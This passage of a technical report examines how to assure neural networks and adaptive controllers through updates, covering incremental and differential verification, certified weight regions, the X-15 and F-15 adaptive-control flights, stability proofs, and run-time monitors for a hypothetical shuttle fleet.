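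Cheng and Yan tested their method on a one-tenth-scale car that used a camera to follow a track. They fine-tuned its network four times, and checking the new versions took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original verification time. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computing time was smaller. The paper's headline figure of 0.16% comes from a test in which the range of inputs grew and the weights stayed the same.

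The proofs also covered only part of the network. Verification tools could not handle the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, so Cheng and Yan froze those layers and verified the ones after them. For the input region, they used the range of internal values recorded while the network processed the dataset, plus a margin. Such a proof could show that the steering output stays within limits for every combination of values in that range, but not which camera images produce those values.

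*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses a different part of the old proof. Its tool, IVAN, saves the tree of cases that the verifier examined for the old network. It removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds, then starts on the new network from the cases at the ends of the remaining branches. If it has to split further, it favours neurons whose splits worked well before. In the paper's small example, a proof from scratch needs nine bound calculations, reusing the whole tree needs five, and reusing the shortened tree needs three.

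IVAN calculates every bound afresh with the new weights, so a badly chosen tree can waste time but can't produce a false proof. These are its speed-ups over a verifier that starts from scratch, where a figure below 1 means that IVAN was slower:

| Network | Neurons | Weights rounded to 16 bits | Weights rounded to 8 bits | Random 2% changes | Random 5% changes | Random 10% changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
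| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, standard | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The paper reports overall average speed-ups of 2.4 times for the image classifiers and 3.8 times for a set of 300-neuron networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In the best case, a proof took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5, a 43-fold speed-up. Hard proofs sped up the most, while easy ones sometimes took slightly longer because of the overhead of storing the tree.

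The gains shrink as the weights change more, because the old cases no longer suit the new network. Ugare and colleagues argue that even a random 2% change to every weight disturbs a network more than rounding or fine-tuning does. But if developers retrained the shuttle classifier from new random starting weights, its individual neurons would have little in common with the old ones, and the old proof tree would probably be useless.

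More recent work on compressed networks shows a similar pattern. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses the logical conflicts that ruled out cases in the old proof. These conflicts carried over well to networks that stored their weights in fewer bits, but less well to pruned networks, which had some weights removed. The paper reports that overall performance may not be satisfactory, largely because of the conventional solver it used.

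The image proofs also provide limited evidence of road safety, because each one covers only small changes to the pixels of a particular picture. It does not cover a picture of the same person in a different position. Nobody can yet define, in terms of pixels, the set of all images that show a person on the ground. Requirements are easier to write for ACAS Xu, because its networks take a few measurements such as distance and speed.

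### Bounding the difference between two versions

Sometimes the operator only needs to know that the new version stays close to the old one. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that comparing bounds calculated separately for the two versions works poorly, because looseness accumulates in both. In the small network, the old *n*₄ lies between 0 and 12 and the retrained one between 0 and 12.3, so the bounds alone allow a difference from −12 to 12.3, and they would allow a difference of up to 12 even between two identical copies of the old network.

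Differential verification calculates bounds on the difference itself as it goes through the two networks together. Before ReLU, the difference at each layer is

old weights × difference so far + change in weights × new version's inputs to that layer.

The first layer of the small network has not changed, so the difference there is zero. At the second layer, one weight, which multiplies *n*₁, has risen by 0.1. Since *n*₁ lies between 0 and 3, the difference is between 0 and 0.3, and ReLU can't increase it. If the developers had proved that the old output never exceeds 6, they would know that the new one never exceeds 6.3.

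Paulsen and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 with the tool ReluDiff. VeryDiff, by Teuber and colleagues, describes the possible values with zonotopes, in which each value is a midpoint plus multiples of shared uncertain quantities. This preserves some of the links between neurons that plain intervals lose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) builds on the method and includes an example in which the calculated difference between two copies of a network is exactly zero.

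VeryDiff can prove that two networks' outputs differ by no more than a set amount. On this task, its median speed-up over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the other. It was over 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose verifier on pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. However, developers can't rely on it to prove every true claim, because it splits only the range of inputs and may never reach an answer.

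Two networks can also produce similar scores but choose different classes. If the old classifier scores a person at 2.0 and a clear path at 1.9, changing either score by 0.2 can reverse the result. Teuber and colleagues found that differential bounds did not help prove that two networks always choose the same class. The old network's top two scores may be arbitrarily close, so any possible change in the wrong direction could reverse its choice.

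They therefore require agreement only where the old network's confidence is at least *δ*. With the usual way of turning scores into confidences, its chosen class must then lead every other by at least

ln(*δ* / (1 − *δ*)).

The more confident a classifier is in its top class, the further that class's raw score must lead every other class's. The minimum lead is zero at 50% confidence, 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%. If a verifier proves that retraining reduces the lead by at most 2, the new version must agree with the old one wherever the old one was at least 90% confident. VeryDiff proved more than four times as many claims of this kind as a general-purpose verifier.

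For the shuttles, this would preserve only the detections that version 11 already made with high confidence. The new version would not be guaranteed to recognise a half-hidden person whom version 11 recognised with 60% confidence. Requiring agreement would also preserve mistakes. If version 11 was 95% confident that a person on the ground was a shadow, a version that corrected the mistake would fail the proof. The developers would have to exclude such images from the region and find other evidence that the new version handles them correctly.

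### Certifying updates before they exist

Verifiers like IVAN and VeryDiff need the new weights before they can start. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a safe region of weights beforehand and keep every update inside it.

Suppose a classifier has a single weight *w* and multiplies it by a measure of how person-like an image is to get a score. A picture of a person measures 4 and must score at least 2, so *w* must be at least 0.5. A picture of an empty road measures 1 and must score at most 1, so *w* can't be above 1. The safe region is 0.5 to 1. If retraining produces 1.2, the system installs 1, the nearest safe value, regardless of why retraining produced 1.2.

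The paper calls such a region a locally invariant domain. For a full network, let *θ* stand for all its weights, and let *φ* be 1 when the network misclassifies an example and 0 when it is right. A connected region *T* that contains the current weights is a locally invariant domain if

the average of *φ*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) ≤ *δ* for every *θ* in *T*,

where the average is over the whole population of inputs *x* and correct labels *y*, and *δ* is the highest acceptable error rate. The current weights have to meet the limit, or no such region exists. A region that contains only the current weights is valid but forbids every update, so the aim is to find a large one.

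The guarantee holds regardless of which data or training method produced the update, so poisoned training images could not push the average error on the original task above *δ*. They could still plant a backdoor if its trigger is too rare in the original data to affect the average.

Finding the largest region of arbitrary shape is impractical, so the researchers mainly use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit. They apply interval bounds to the weights instead of the inputs. For each labelled image, the calculation finds the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If any other class's highest score exceeds the correct class's lowest, the image counts as an error. The share of such images is the certified error. It usually overstates the worst error that any single set of weights in the box would produce, because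 the weights that fail on one image may work well on another. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

To enlarge the box without breaking the limit, the optimiser uses the score

size of the box + *λ* × (*δ* − certified error).

The optimiser changes the box to raise this score. Whenever the error is above *δ*, it also increases the penalty *λ*, so that further violations lower the score more. Accuracy changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for this kind of optimisation, so the optimiser uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The researchers then calculate the final certificate with accuracy itself.

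The biggest box isn't necessarily the most useful. Suppose two weights both start at 0.5, and the requirement holds as long as their sum is no more than 2. One valid box lets both weights rise to 1, while another lets the first rise to 1.5 but keeps the second at 0.5. An update to 1.4 and 0.5 fits only in the second box. In one of the paper's tests, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task appeared early. The method therefore saves several boxes and uses either the one closest to the proposed update or the one that gives the best results on the new data.

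Projection moves the weights to the nearest point in the box by setting each out-of-range weight to its nearest limit. The researchers do this during training so that later steps can adjust to the limits. Projecting only once, at the end, would also satisfy the guarantee, but might leave a combination of weights that performs badly on the new task. The guarantee doesn't cover how well the network learned anything new, so developers have to run their release tests on the projected version.

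For a series of tasks, the system keeps the weights inside the overlap of all the regions. This also prevents bio-creep in the certified property, because the tenth update must meet the same error limit as the first.

### How much the networks could still learn

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on Split-MNIST, which divides handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. A network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer learned the tasks in order. In the easiest version, the network received each image along with the pair it belonged to, and it still classified earlier digits well under all the methods designed to limit forgetting. In the harder versions, the network had to separate odd digits from even ones without that information, or recognise every digit it had seen so far. Accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, but the certified method remained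 competitive with methods that give no guarantee.

Certification left little room for learning in the hardest version. In a test with just two tasks, a network confined to an ordinary certified box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task raised this to 39%. Accuracy reached 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the weights, using sample data from the second task to choose which to leave free. The standard deviation between runs was at least 15 percentage points. The method would therefore work much better for a manufacturer that knew the purpose of its next update, which a change control plan already requires it to describe.

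Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet, an earlier method that also restricts weights to intervals. Calculating the region took about 13 of the 43 seconds.

Split-CIFAR-10 uses small photographs in ten classes, again divided into five tasks. The researchers trained all of ResNet-18 on the first task, then tuned only the end of the network on later tasks. The main text calls this part the final linear layer, but an appendix describes it as a small classifier with more than one layer. In both accounts, the layers that turn pixels into features stayed fixed. When the task was to separate animals from vehicles, the method was more accurate than the alternatives, though its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy it achieved. Learning to distinguish a growing number of classes remained very difficult for every method.

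The language tests also left the large models unchanged. Five commercial or open models turned text into lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech from those numbers. They certified a region for that layer on one dataset, then updated the layer on five others. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than with unrestricted training, but the certificates guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original data. A similar test started with English sentiment analysis and added other languages, and its results were close to those of a standard method that has no guarantee. These results support certified updates to a small classifier attached to a language model. They give much less support to the paper's claim that the method can in principle accommodate arbitrarily large models, because the researchers did not update the large models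 themselves.

### From a sample to a guarantee

The definition limits the average error over every image the network might receive from the original population, but developers have only a sample. The researchers propose a correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall below the true average. For *N* independent images and a probability *β* of being wrong, the certified error on the sample must satisfy

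certified error ≤ *δ* − √(ln(1/*β*) / (2*N*)).

At 95% confidence, *β* is 0.05 and ln(1/*β*) is about 3.0. With 10,000 images, the correction is √(3.0/20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the developers need a certified error of no more than about 3.8% on the sample.

| Images | Correction | Highest certified sample error for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
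| 100 | 12.2 points | Impossible |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 3.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 4.6% |

Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but stricter than necessary here. Each image either passes or fails, so developers could use an exact binomial calculation instead, which would allow a certified error of about 4.6% on 10,000 images.

Both calculations assume that the region was fixed before anyone looked at the sample. If the optimiser used the same images to choose the region, it could have extended the box in directions that are harmless for those images but harmful for others. The shuttle classifier's box has 50 million adjustable limits, two for each of its 25 million weights, so the optimiser would have had many opportunities to do this. The certified error on those images would then probably be too low, for the same reason that the best of 20 candidates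 looks better than it is. Using the network's training images makes this worse, because the network already fits them unusually well.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues specify an evaluation set that developers hold out during training. But their published algorithm for Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10 calculates the region from the same dataset used to train the network. If the experiments followed that algorithm, the certificates are valid for the training images, but the Hoeffding correction does not extend them to new images.

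The shuttle developers could avoid the problem by using one set of images to train the classifier, another to shape the region and a third to certify it. If they save several regions to choose from later, they have to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among those regions. The language experiments saved a region every 20 steps for 700 steps, or 35 in all. Certifying 35 regions on the same 10,000 fresh images would increase the correction to 1.8 points and lower the highest acceptable sample error to 3.2%.

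### Where the guarantee stops

Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider. Even without this looseness, small permitted changes compound. In a chain of ten neurons whose weights are all 1, allowing each weight to vary by 10% lets the output range from 0.35 to 2.59 times its original value. To keep the final bounds useful, the optimiser has to restrict the early layers most, and the researchers warn that in a deep network it may effectively freeze them. Such a network could adjust how it uses the features it already extracts, but could hardly learn new ones.

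Freezing selected weights is not a reliable way to keep a large language model safe through updates. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tested four methods for finding the weights responsible for safe behaviour, and found that they identified different weights on different datasets, with no stable overlap. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reports that freezing a fraction of a model's weights did not adequately preserve its safety during fine-tuning. It attributes this to safety information being spread across many weights, so that changes to the unfrozen ones can still overwrite it. A certified box avoids this weakness because its proof covers every weight, but nobody has shown that a useful box exists for a whole language model.

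The guarantee also holds only if future inputs resemble the certification data. If the streets or the weather change, the developers need new images and a new region, and the current weights may not qualify for one.

The proof also covers only the property the developers wrote down. A region certified only for overall error could include a version that misses every person on the ground. The developers could certify a second region for error on images of people on the ground, and keep updates inside the overlap. But with only 100 of those images, the correction is 12.2 percentage points, so they couldn't certify a 5% limit even if the certified error were zero.

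Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that their method could help manufacturers meet the FDA's expectations for planned changes. A certified region would fit well among the acceptance criteria in a change control plan, but it would not replace the plan's other tests.

Projection protects the system only if every update goes through it. If the projection step is part of the training program, an engineer who uses a different program can skip it. The release server should compare each weight in the finished file with its two limits and sign the file only if every weight is within range. It should run this check after compression, because rounding could push a weight from 1.00 to 1.01 when the limit is 1. The limits need their own signature and two-person approval, or somebody could widen them to fit the update.

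## Keeping behaviour within limits while a system learns in use

A release server can check a finished file, but a component that learns online has no final version to check because it keeps changing in use. NASA once flew a neural network that could adjust its weights every 0.0125 seconds, too fast for engineers to test each new version before the aircraft used it.

Developers therefore have to assure the parts that stay fixed, the learning rule and the limits around it. The safety case has to claim that every version the rule can produce within these limits behaves acceptably, which is much harder to support than the same claim about a single version. It also fits poorly with aviation practice. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a report for NASA, states that civil certification assumes developers have completely specified and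 verified a system's correct behaviour before it operates. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) had noted that flight controllers with learning algorithms had not reached commercial use after five decades of research, and pointed to the certification process as the reason.

### The adaptive controller on the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. It flew from dense air into almost none, so moving a control surface by one degree had a large effect at low altitude and hardly any at the top of the flight. The controller's gain sets how far the surfaces move to correct a given error in the aircraft's rotation. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its own gains. Its behaviour depended on the conditions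 it had encountered in flight, like that of a neural network that learns in use.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed its rule. The controller filtered its own commands to pick out oscillations at around 0.5 cycles per second, where instability was likely to show, and calculated

*y* = |filtered command| − *k*,

where *k* is the largest acceptable oscillation. It lowered the gain when *y* was positive and raised it otherwise, so the gain stayed as high as it could without visible oscillation. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two aircraft or higher.

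On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 bomber releases the X-15-3 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor starts to disturb the electrical system, and continues for nearly three minutes |
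| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, which exceeds its set angles and starts a slow drift to the right |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small thrusters that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
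| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

The oscillation at 10:34:37 was a limit cycle, meaning that it sustained itself, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that its loads destroyed the aircraft. They trace the start of the accident to the experiment's motor, not the MH-96. Managers had not required anyone to test the motor for flight conditions. They also think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the warnings appeared. But engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, and its design let a failure interfere with the pilot's control. The last protection against the adaptive controller was for Adams to remember to disengage it when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to. Doing so would probably have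 prevented the oscillation, but the evidence suggests that he forgot under an extremely high workload.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight by removing 80% of the effectiveness of one combined pitch and roll surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, spun and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller designed around a stability proof, the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre despite the same failure. They claim that all of the X-15's flights would have ended safely with such a controller, but simulating one assumed failure can't support that claim. The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking, and it left out the pilot's misleading display and the decisions on the ground.

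NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller, planned for the Space Launch System rocket, that borrows concepts from the X-15's design.

### A neural network that learned in flight

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes a 2006 NASA test in which a neural network learned in real time aboard a modified F-15, with the aim of keeping a damaged aircraft flyable. To imitate damage, the flight computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch (nose up or down) and roll. When the pilot then moved the stick to pitch the aircraft, it rolled more than it pitched.

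Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe the learning rule, which in simplified form is

change in weight = −*G* × (error × input + damping) × 0.0125,

where *G* sets the speed of learning and the error is the gap between the aircraft's response and the desired one. The team added two limits. Each weight had a maximum size, and a dead zone stopped the network from learning from small errors. To set the dead zones, the engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and took 120% of the errors they observed.

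Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10. Both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for precise tracking. With the stabilator frozen, their ratings were:

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
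| Normal setting | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The pilots generally found that learning improved the pitch response. In one of Pilot A's flights it also cut the unwanted roll by about 30% at the frequency that mattered most. But Pilot B twice got into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep each other going.

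Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced one of these oscillations to particular weights. A weight that fed roll motion into the pitch command had settled at 0.33. Another weight, in the roll network, could have offset it by moving from −0.15 to −0.50, which its limit allowed. It did not move because the roll errors stayed within the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. Every weight was within its own limit, but the combination still caused the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to trivial errors.

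The sample is very small, and the pilots were learning too. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 through practice alone, which left little for the network to improve.

### What a stability proof guarantees

A stability proof can cover every version that a learning rule will ever produce. In this simple example, *x* is an aircraft's roll rate, *u* is the control command and *a* is an unknown constant that describes how the aircraft behaves by itself:

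rate of change of *x* = *ax* + *u*.

The designers want the aircraft to follow a reference model, an ideal aircraft whose roll rate *xₘ* changes at the rate −*xₘ* + *r*, where *r* is the pilot's command. They set *u* = *r* − *kx*. If *k* were exactly *a* + 1, the aircraft would behave like the model. Since nobody knows *a*, the controller has to learn *k* from the error *e* = *x* − *xₘ*:

rate of change of *k* = *γex*,

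where *γ* is the speed of learning. Let *φ* be the amount by which *k* differs from *a* + 1. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's shows that *e* changes at the rate −*e* − *φx*. Now define

*V* = *e*²/2 + *φ*²/(2*γ*).

Its rate of change is

*e*(−*e* − *φx*) + *φex* = −*e*²,

which is never positive, so *V* can never grow. Suppose the error starts at 0, *k* starts 2 below its correct value and *γ* is 4. Then *V* starts at 4/8 = 0.5, and since *e*²/2 can't exceed *V*, the error can never exceed 1 in either direction. No test of individual versions could establish that. The proof does not promise that *k* will reach the right value, though. If the pilot flies straight and level, *x* stays near zero and the controller learns almost nothing.

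The proof also assumes that the equation has the right form, that *a* stays constant, that the sensors are exact, and that the controls respond instantly and without limit. Suppose *a* is 1 and the control surfaces can't produce a command larger than 1. If a gust pushes *x* to 1.2, then *x* grows at a rate of at least 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, whatever the controller has learned. In Dydek and colleagues' design, the controller calculates how much of the error comes from such limits and learns only from the rest. This prevents it from learning incorrectly from that error, but doesn't increase the available control, so *x* would still grow in this example.

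Delay can also make a fast learner overreact on a real aircraft, because it makes a new correction before it can measure the effect of the last one. The equations don't show this problem. In them, faster learning is always better, and raising *γ* to 100 lowers the bound on the error from 1 to 0.2. *L1 Adaptive Control*, a set of slides on a newer method, notes that choosing the best learning speed used to rely heavily on expensive repeated simulation. The newer method separates the speed of learning from robustness and guarantees that the controller tolerates a certain amount of delay.

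In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby suggests splitting the proof in two. One half shows that the conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation stays small, and the other shows that the adaptation stays small if the conventional part works properly. Each half relies on the other, so the argument is circular unless both conditions hold at the start and each step preserves them. A monitor could limit the size of the adaptation directly.

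All these proofs require an equation that describes the controlled system. Engineers can write one for an aircraft's roll or a shuttle's brakes, but not for how street scenes produce pixels. They therefore have to place the limits on the shuttle's pedestrian classifier outside the learned component.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance surrounds a learned function with simpler parts that engineers can verify. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, and the aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers its use in aircraft. On a shuttle that learned how to drive its route, it would have four parts:

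- The learned function chooses the speed and steering in normal driving.
- The monitor checks whether the shuttle is approaching a limit, using inputs that engineers trust.
- The recovery function brakes in a straight line until the shuttle stops.
- The switching rule decides when the recovery function takes over and when it hands control back.

Learning must not be able to alter the last three. Their code and thresholds are part of the approved baseline, so changing them needs the same authority as any other update.

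In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) find compelling evidence that the pattern works in aviation, but doubt that it transfers easily to machine learning. Aviation grades software from level A, the most rigorous, to level E. If the monitor, switch and recovery function meet level A, current practice lets the complex function drop to level C, but no lower. The monitor must also detect every failure of the complex function in all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think engineers can probably meet this last requirement by isolating the monitor, but they find it unclear whether a neural network can meet level C or whether a monitor can detect all its failures.

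### When the monitor has to act

A monitor has to switch to the recovery function while that function can still prevent harm. For the shuttle, this means switching before it is in danger, while it still has room to stop.

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at speed *v* towards a person. Up to *t* seconds pass before the brakes take effect, including the wait for the monitor's next check. In the worst case, the learned function accelerates at *a* during that time, so braking starts from a speed of *v* + *at*. The brakes slow the shuttle at *b*, the person may be walking towards it at speed *w*, and *m* is a margin for measurement error. The switching distance is

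*D* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) + *w*(*t* + (*v* + *at*)/*b*) + *m*.

The first two terms give the distance covered before braking and the third gives the braking distance. The fourth is how far the person walks before the shuttle stops. Take *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 3 m/s² on a dry road and *m* = 1 m. At 20 km/h, which is 5.56 m/s, with the person standing still,

*D* = 2.78 + 0.13 + 6.11 + 0 + 1 ≈ 10.0 m.

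Other conditions give these distances, with *w* = 1.5 m/s for a walking person and *b* = 2 m/s² on a wet road:

| Speed | Dry road, person standing | Dry road, person walking towards shuttle | Wet road, person walking towards shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 4.3 m | 6.7 m | 8.4 m |
| 20 km/h | 10.0 m | 13.8 m | 18.4 m |
| 30 km/h | 18.3 m | 23.5 m | 32.2 m |

If the monitor switched only when the shuttle was 8 metres from the standing person at 20 km/h, the shuttle could still hit them at about 9 km/h. If somebody steps out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, switching at 20 km/h won't help. The monitor therefore also has to cap the speed at about 10 km/h on a dry road wherever the shuttle can't see further than 5 metres.

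The value of *b* has to come from a source that learning can't change. If the monitor used the learned function's estimate of how well the brakes work, an error in learning would also move the switching point.

### False alarms and repeated switching

A cautious monitor can stop the shuttle when nothing is wrong. A monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour day. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, each shuttle brakes hard for no reason almost three times a day, or 576 times a day across the fleet of 200. Standing passengers may fall, and the vehicle behind may not stop in time.

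The operator could require two alarms in a row, but the extra tenth of a second would lengthen the switching distance at 20 km/h from 10.0 to 10.8 metres. If the errors were independent, the fleet would then have about one false stop every 170 days. In practice the errors are often related. For example, steam from a drain can disrupt a sensor for a whole second and trigger ten alarms in a row.

Repeated switching happens because braking shortens the switching distance. For example, the recovery function might take over 10 metres from a standing person and slow the shuttle from 20 to 18 km/h. The switching distance is then 8.7 metres and, if the brakes responded quickly, the shuttle is still 9 metres away. Under a simple rule, control would return to the learned function, which might accelerate, and the monitor would soon switch again. The usual remedy is a stricter condition for returning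 control than for taking it, such as waiting until the shuttle has stopped and the path has been clear for three seconds, although this keeps the shuttle stationary for longer.

Interventions by the recovery function can also create a feedback loop like the one that turned off the sepsis program's alarm. The learner's records show fast approaches that ended without harm, so it can learn to treat them as safe. To prevent this, the developers can pause learning while the recovery function drives, or count every intervention as a failure.

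### Shields, constrained learning and limits on parameters

A shield corrects individual actions instead of taking over. Before each command reaches the motors, the shield checks whether the shuttle could still stop afterwards. If not, it substitutes the nearest command that leaves enough room. On a dry road, ten metres from a standing person, it would allow any speed up to 20 km/h and reduce a request for 25 km/h to 20. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of their own actions, lists shielding as a representative defence at the point where a decision becomes an action.

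The shield's guarantee holds whatever the weights are, so it also covers the learning period. How much the shield slows the shuttle depends on its assumptions. If it has to allow for the person walking towards the shuttle, the permitted speed at ten metres falls to about 15 km/h. On a busy 300-metre street where somebody is always about ten metres ahead, the journey then takes 72 seconds instead of 54.

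Constrained reinforcement learning builds the limit into the learning instead. In reinforcement learning, a component tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The constrained kind seeks the highest average reward for which an average cost stays below a limit. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward,

score = reward − *λ* × cost,

and raises *λ* as long as the cost is above its limit. Suppose the shuttles are choosing a speed for a shared square, the cost is the number of times per trip that a shuttle passes too close to somebody, and the limit is 0.01. These figures are invented:

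| Speed | Minutes saved per trip | Close passes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0 | 0.002 |
| 15 km/h | 2 | 0.01 |
| 20 km/h | 3 | 0.05 |

At first *λ* is zero and the shuttles drive at 20 km/h. Every evening the system adds 150 × (average cost − 0.01) to *λ*, which is 6 a day at that speed. The shuttles slow to 15 km/h only once *λ* exceeds 25, which takes five days. In that time, at 4,000 trips a day, they make 1,000 close passes. After that they meet the constraint exactly, with 40 close passes a day.

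The method suits unwanted behaviour that the operator can tolerate on average, such as uncomfortable braking. It is a poor way to prevent collisions, because the learner has to cause some before the penalty rises, and because a vehicle can meet an acceptable average while still being dangerous at one junction. Developers can let the learner make its early mistakes in a simulator, but then have to show that simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones.

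Limits on parameters restrict how far or how fast the learned values may move. For example, if a shuttle learns how quickly its brakes slow it, the developers might let this estimate change by at most 0.05 m/s² a day, so that one morning with a faulty sensor does little damage. But if wet leaves cut the actual deceleration from 3 to 2 m/s² overnight, the estimate needs 20 days to catch up. Until it starts to fall, the learned function underestimates the stopping distance from 20 km/h by about 2.6 metres. NASA's F-15 had the same difficulty because its dead zones excluded important errors as well as trivial ones.

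The F-15 flights also show why a separate limit for each weight is weak evidence about behaviour, unless a proof covers every combination of weights within the limits. The certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have such a proof.

These methods can work together. A shuttle operator could use a shield to prevent collisions, a constraint to limit average discomfort, and parameter limits to keep a bad day's data from spoiling what the shuttle learned over the previous month.

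### Does a verified monitor make learning harmless?

If the monitor and recovery function keep the shuttle safe whatever the learned function commands, the weights behind those commands don't matter, and nobody has to assure the learning. This reasoning is valid, but it requires a monitor that detects every danger, a recovery function that always works and a specification that includes every hazard.

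The monitor can't see a danger if it relies on the same perception as the learned function. Suppose the fleet meets 2,400 people lying or sitting in the road each year, and that learning in use raises the classifier's miss rate for them from 5% to 25%. The number of people that both the classifier and the monitor miss would be:

| Monitor's source of information | Classifier misses 5% | Classifier misses 25% |
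|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own detections | 120 a year | 600 a year |
| A separate laser scanner that misses 2%, independently | 2.4 a year | 12 a year |

The separate scanner makes the system far safer, but the change in the classifier still makes the system miss five times as many people. Learning would be harmless only if the monitor never missed anyone.

Fenn and colleagues report an objection to independent monitors from researchers who propose a different architecture. These researchers argue that the main system's perception will always be better resourced than the monitor's, so the monitor should use the same inputs. The objection would be serious if the monitor relied on a cheap scanner that missed 20% of people. Sharing the camera's raw images is also less risky than sharing the classifier's conclusions, though glare would still blind both the main system and the monitor.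 Wang and colleagues warn of common-mode failure, where one fault defeats several parts at once, in systems whose prediction and control share learned representations. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are machine-learned, and an operator that retrained such a monitor would have to assure that change as well.

A safe fallback may not exist. A shuttle can usually stop safely, but not on a level crossing with a train approaching, so its monitor would have to keep it off the crossing until the far side was clear. An aircraft can't stop in flight. The F-15 pilots could return to an undamaged aircraft because the damage was simulated. On an aircraft with real damage, the conventional controller may be unable to cope, and switching back to it could be more dangerous than staying with the learning one. Rushby therefore considers removing the monitor's limit on adaptation as a last resort.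 Doing so gives up the guarantee when the crew most depends on the controller.

The hazard may also be missing from the monitor's specification. A monitor that measures the distance to people ahead will not detect that the learned function has started braking sharply for shadows, even though the cyclist behind may hit the shuttle, or that the shuttle has learned to pull away while a passenger's coat is caught in the door. Bloomfield and colleagues widen the specification by using separate guards for the environment, the component's health and its behaviour, but each guard still checks only what its designers thought of. Fenn and colleagues regard surprises within apparently familiar conditions as especially hard to specify. The roll oscillation on the F-15 was one such surprise. Pilot B noticed it, but its errors stayed below the thresholds that engineers had derived from simulated flights.

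## Installing, monitoring and reversing an update

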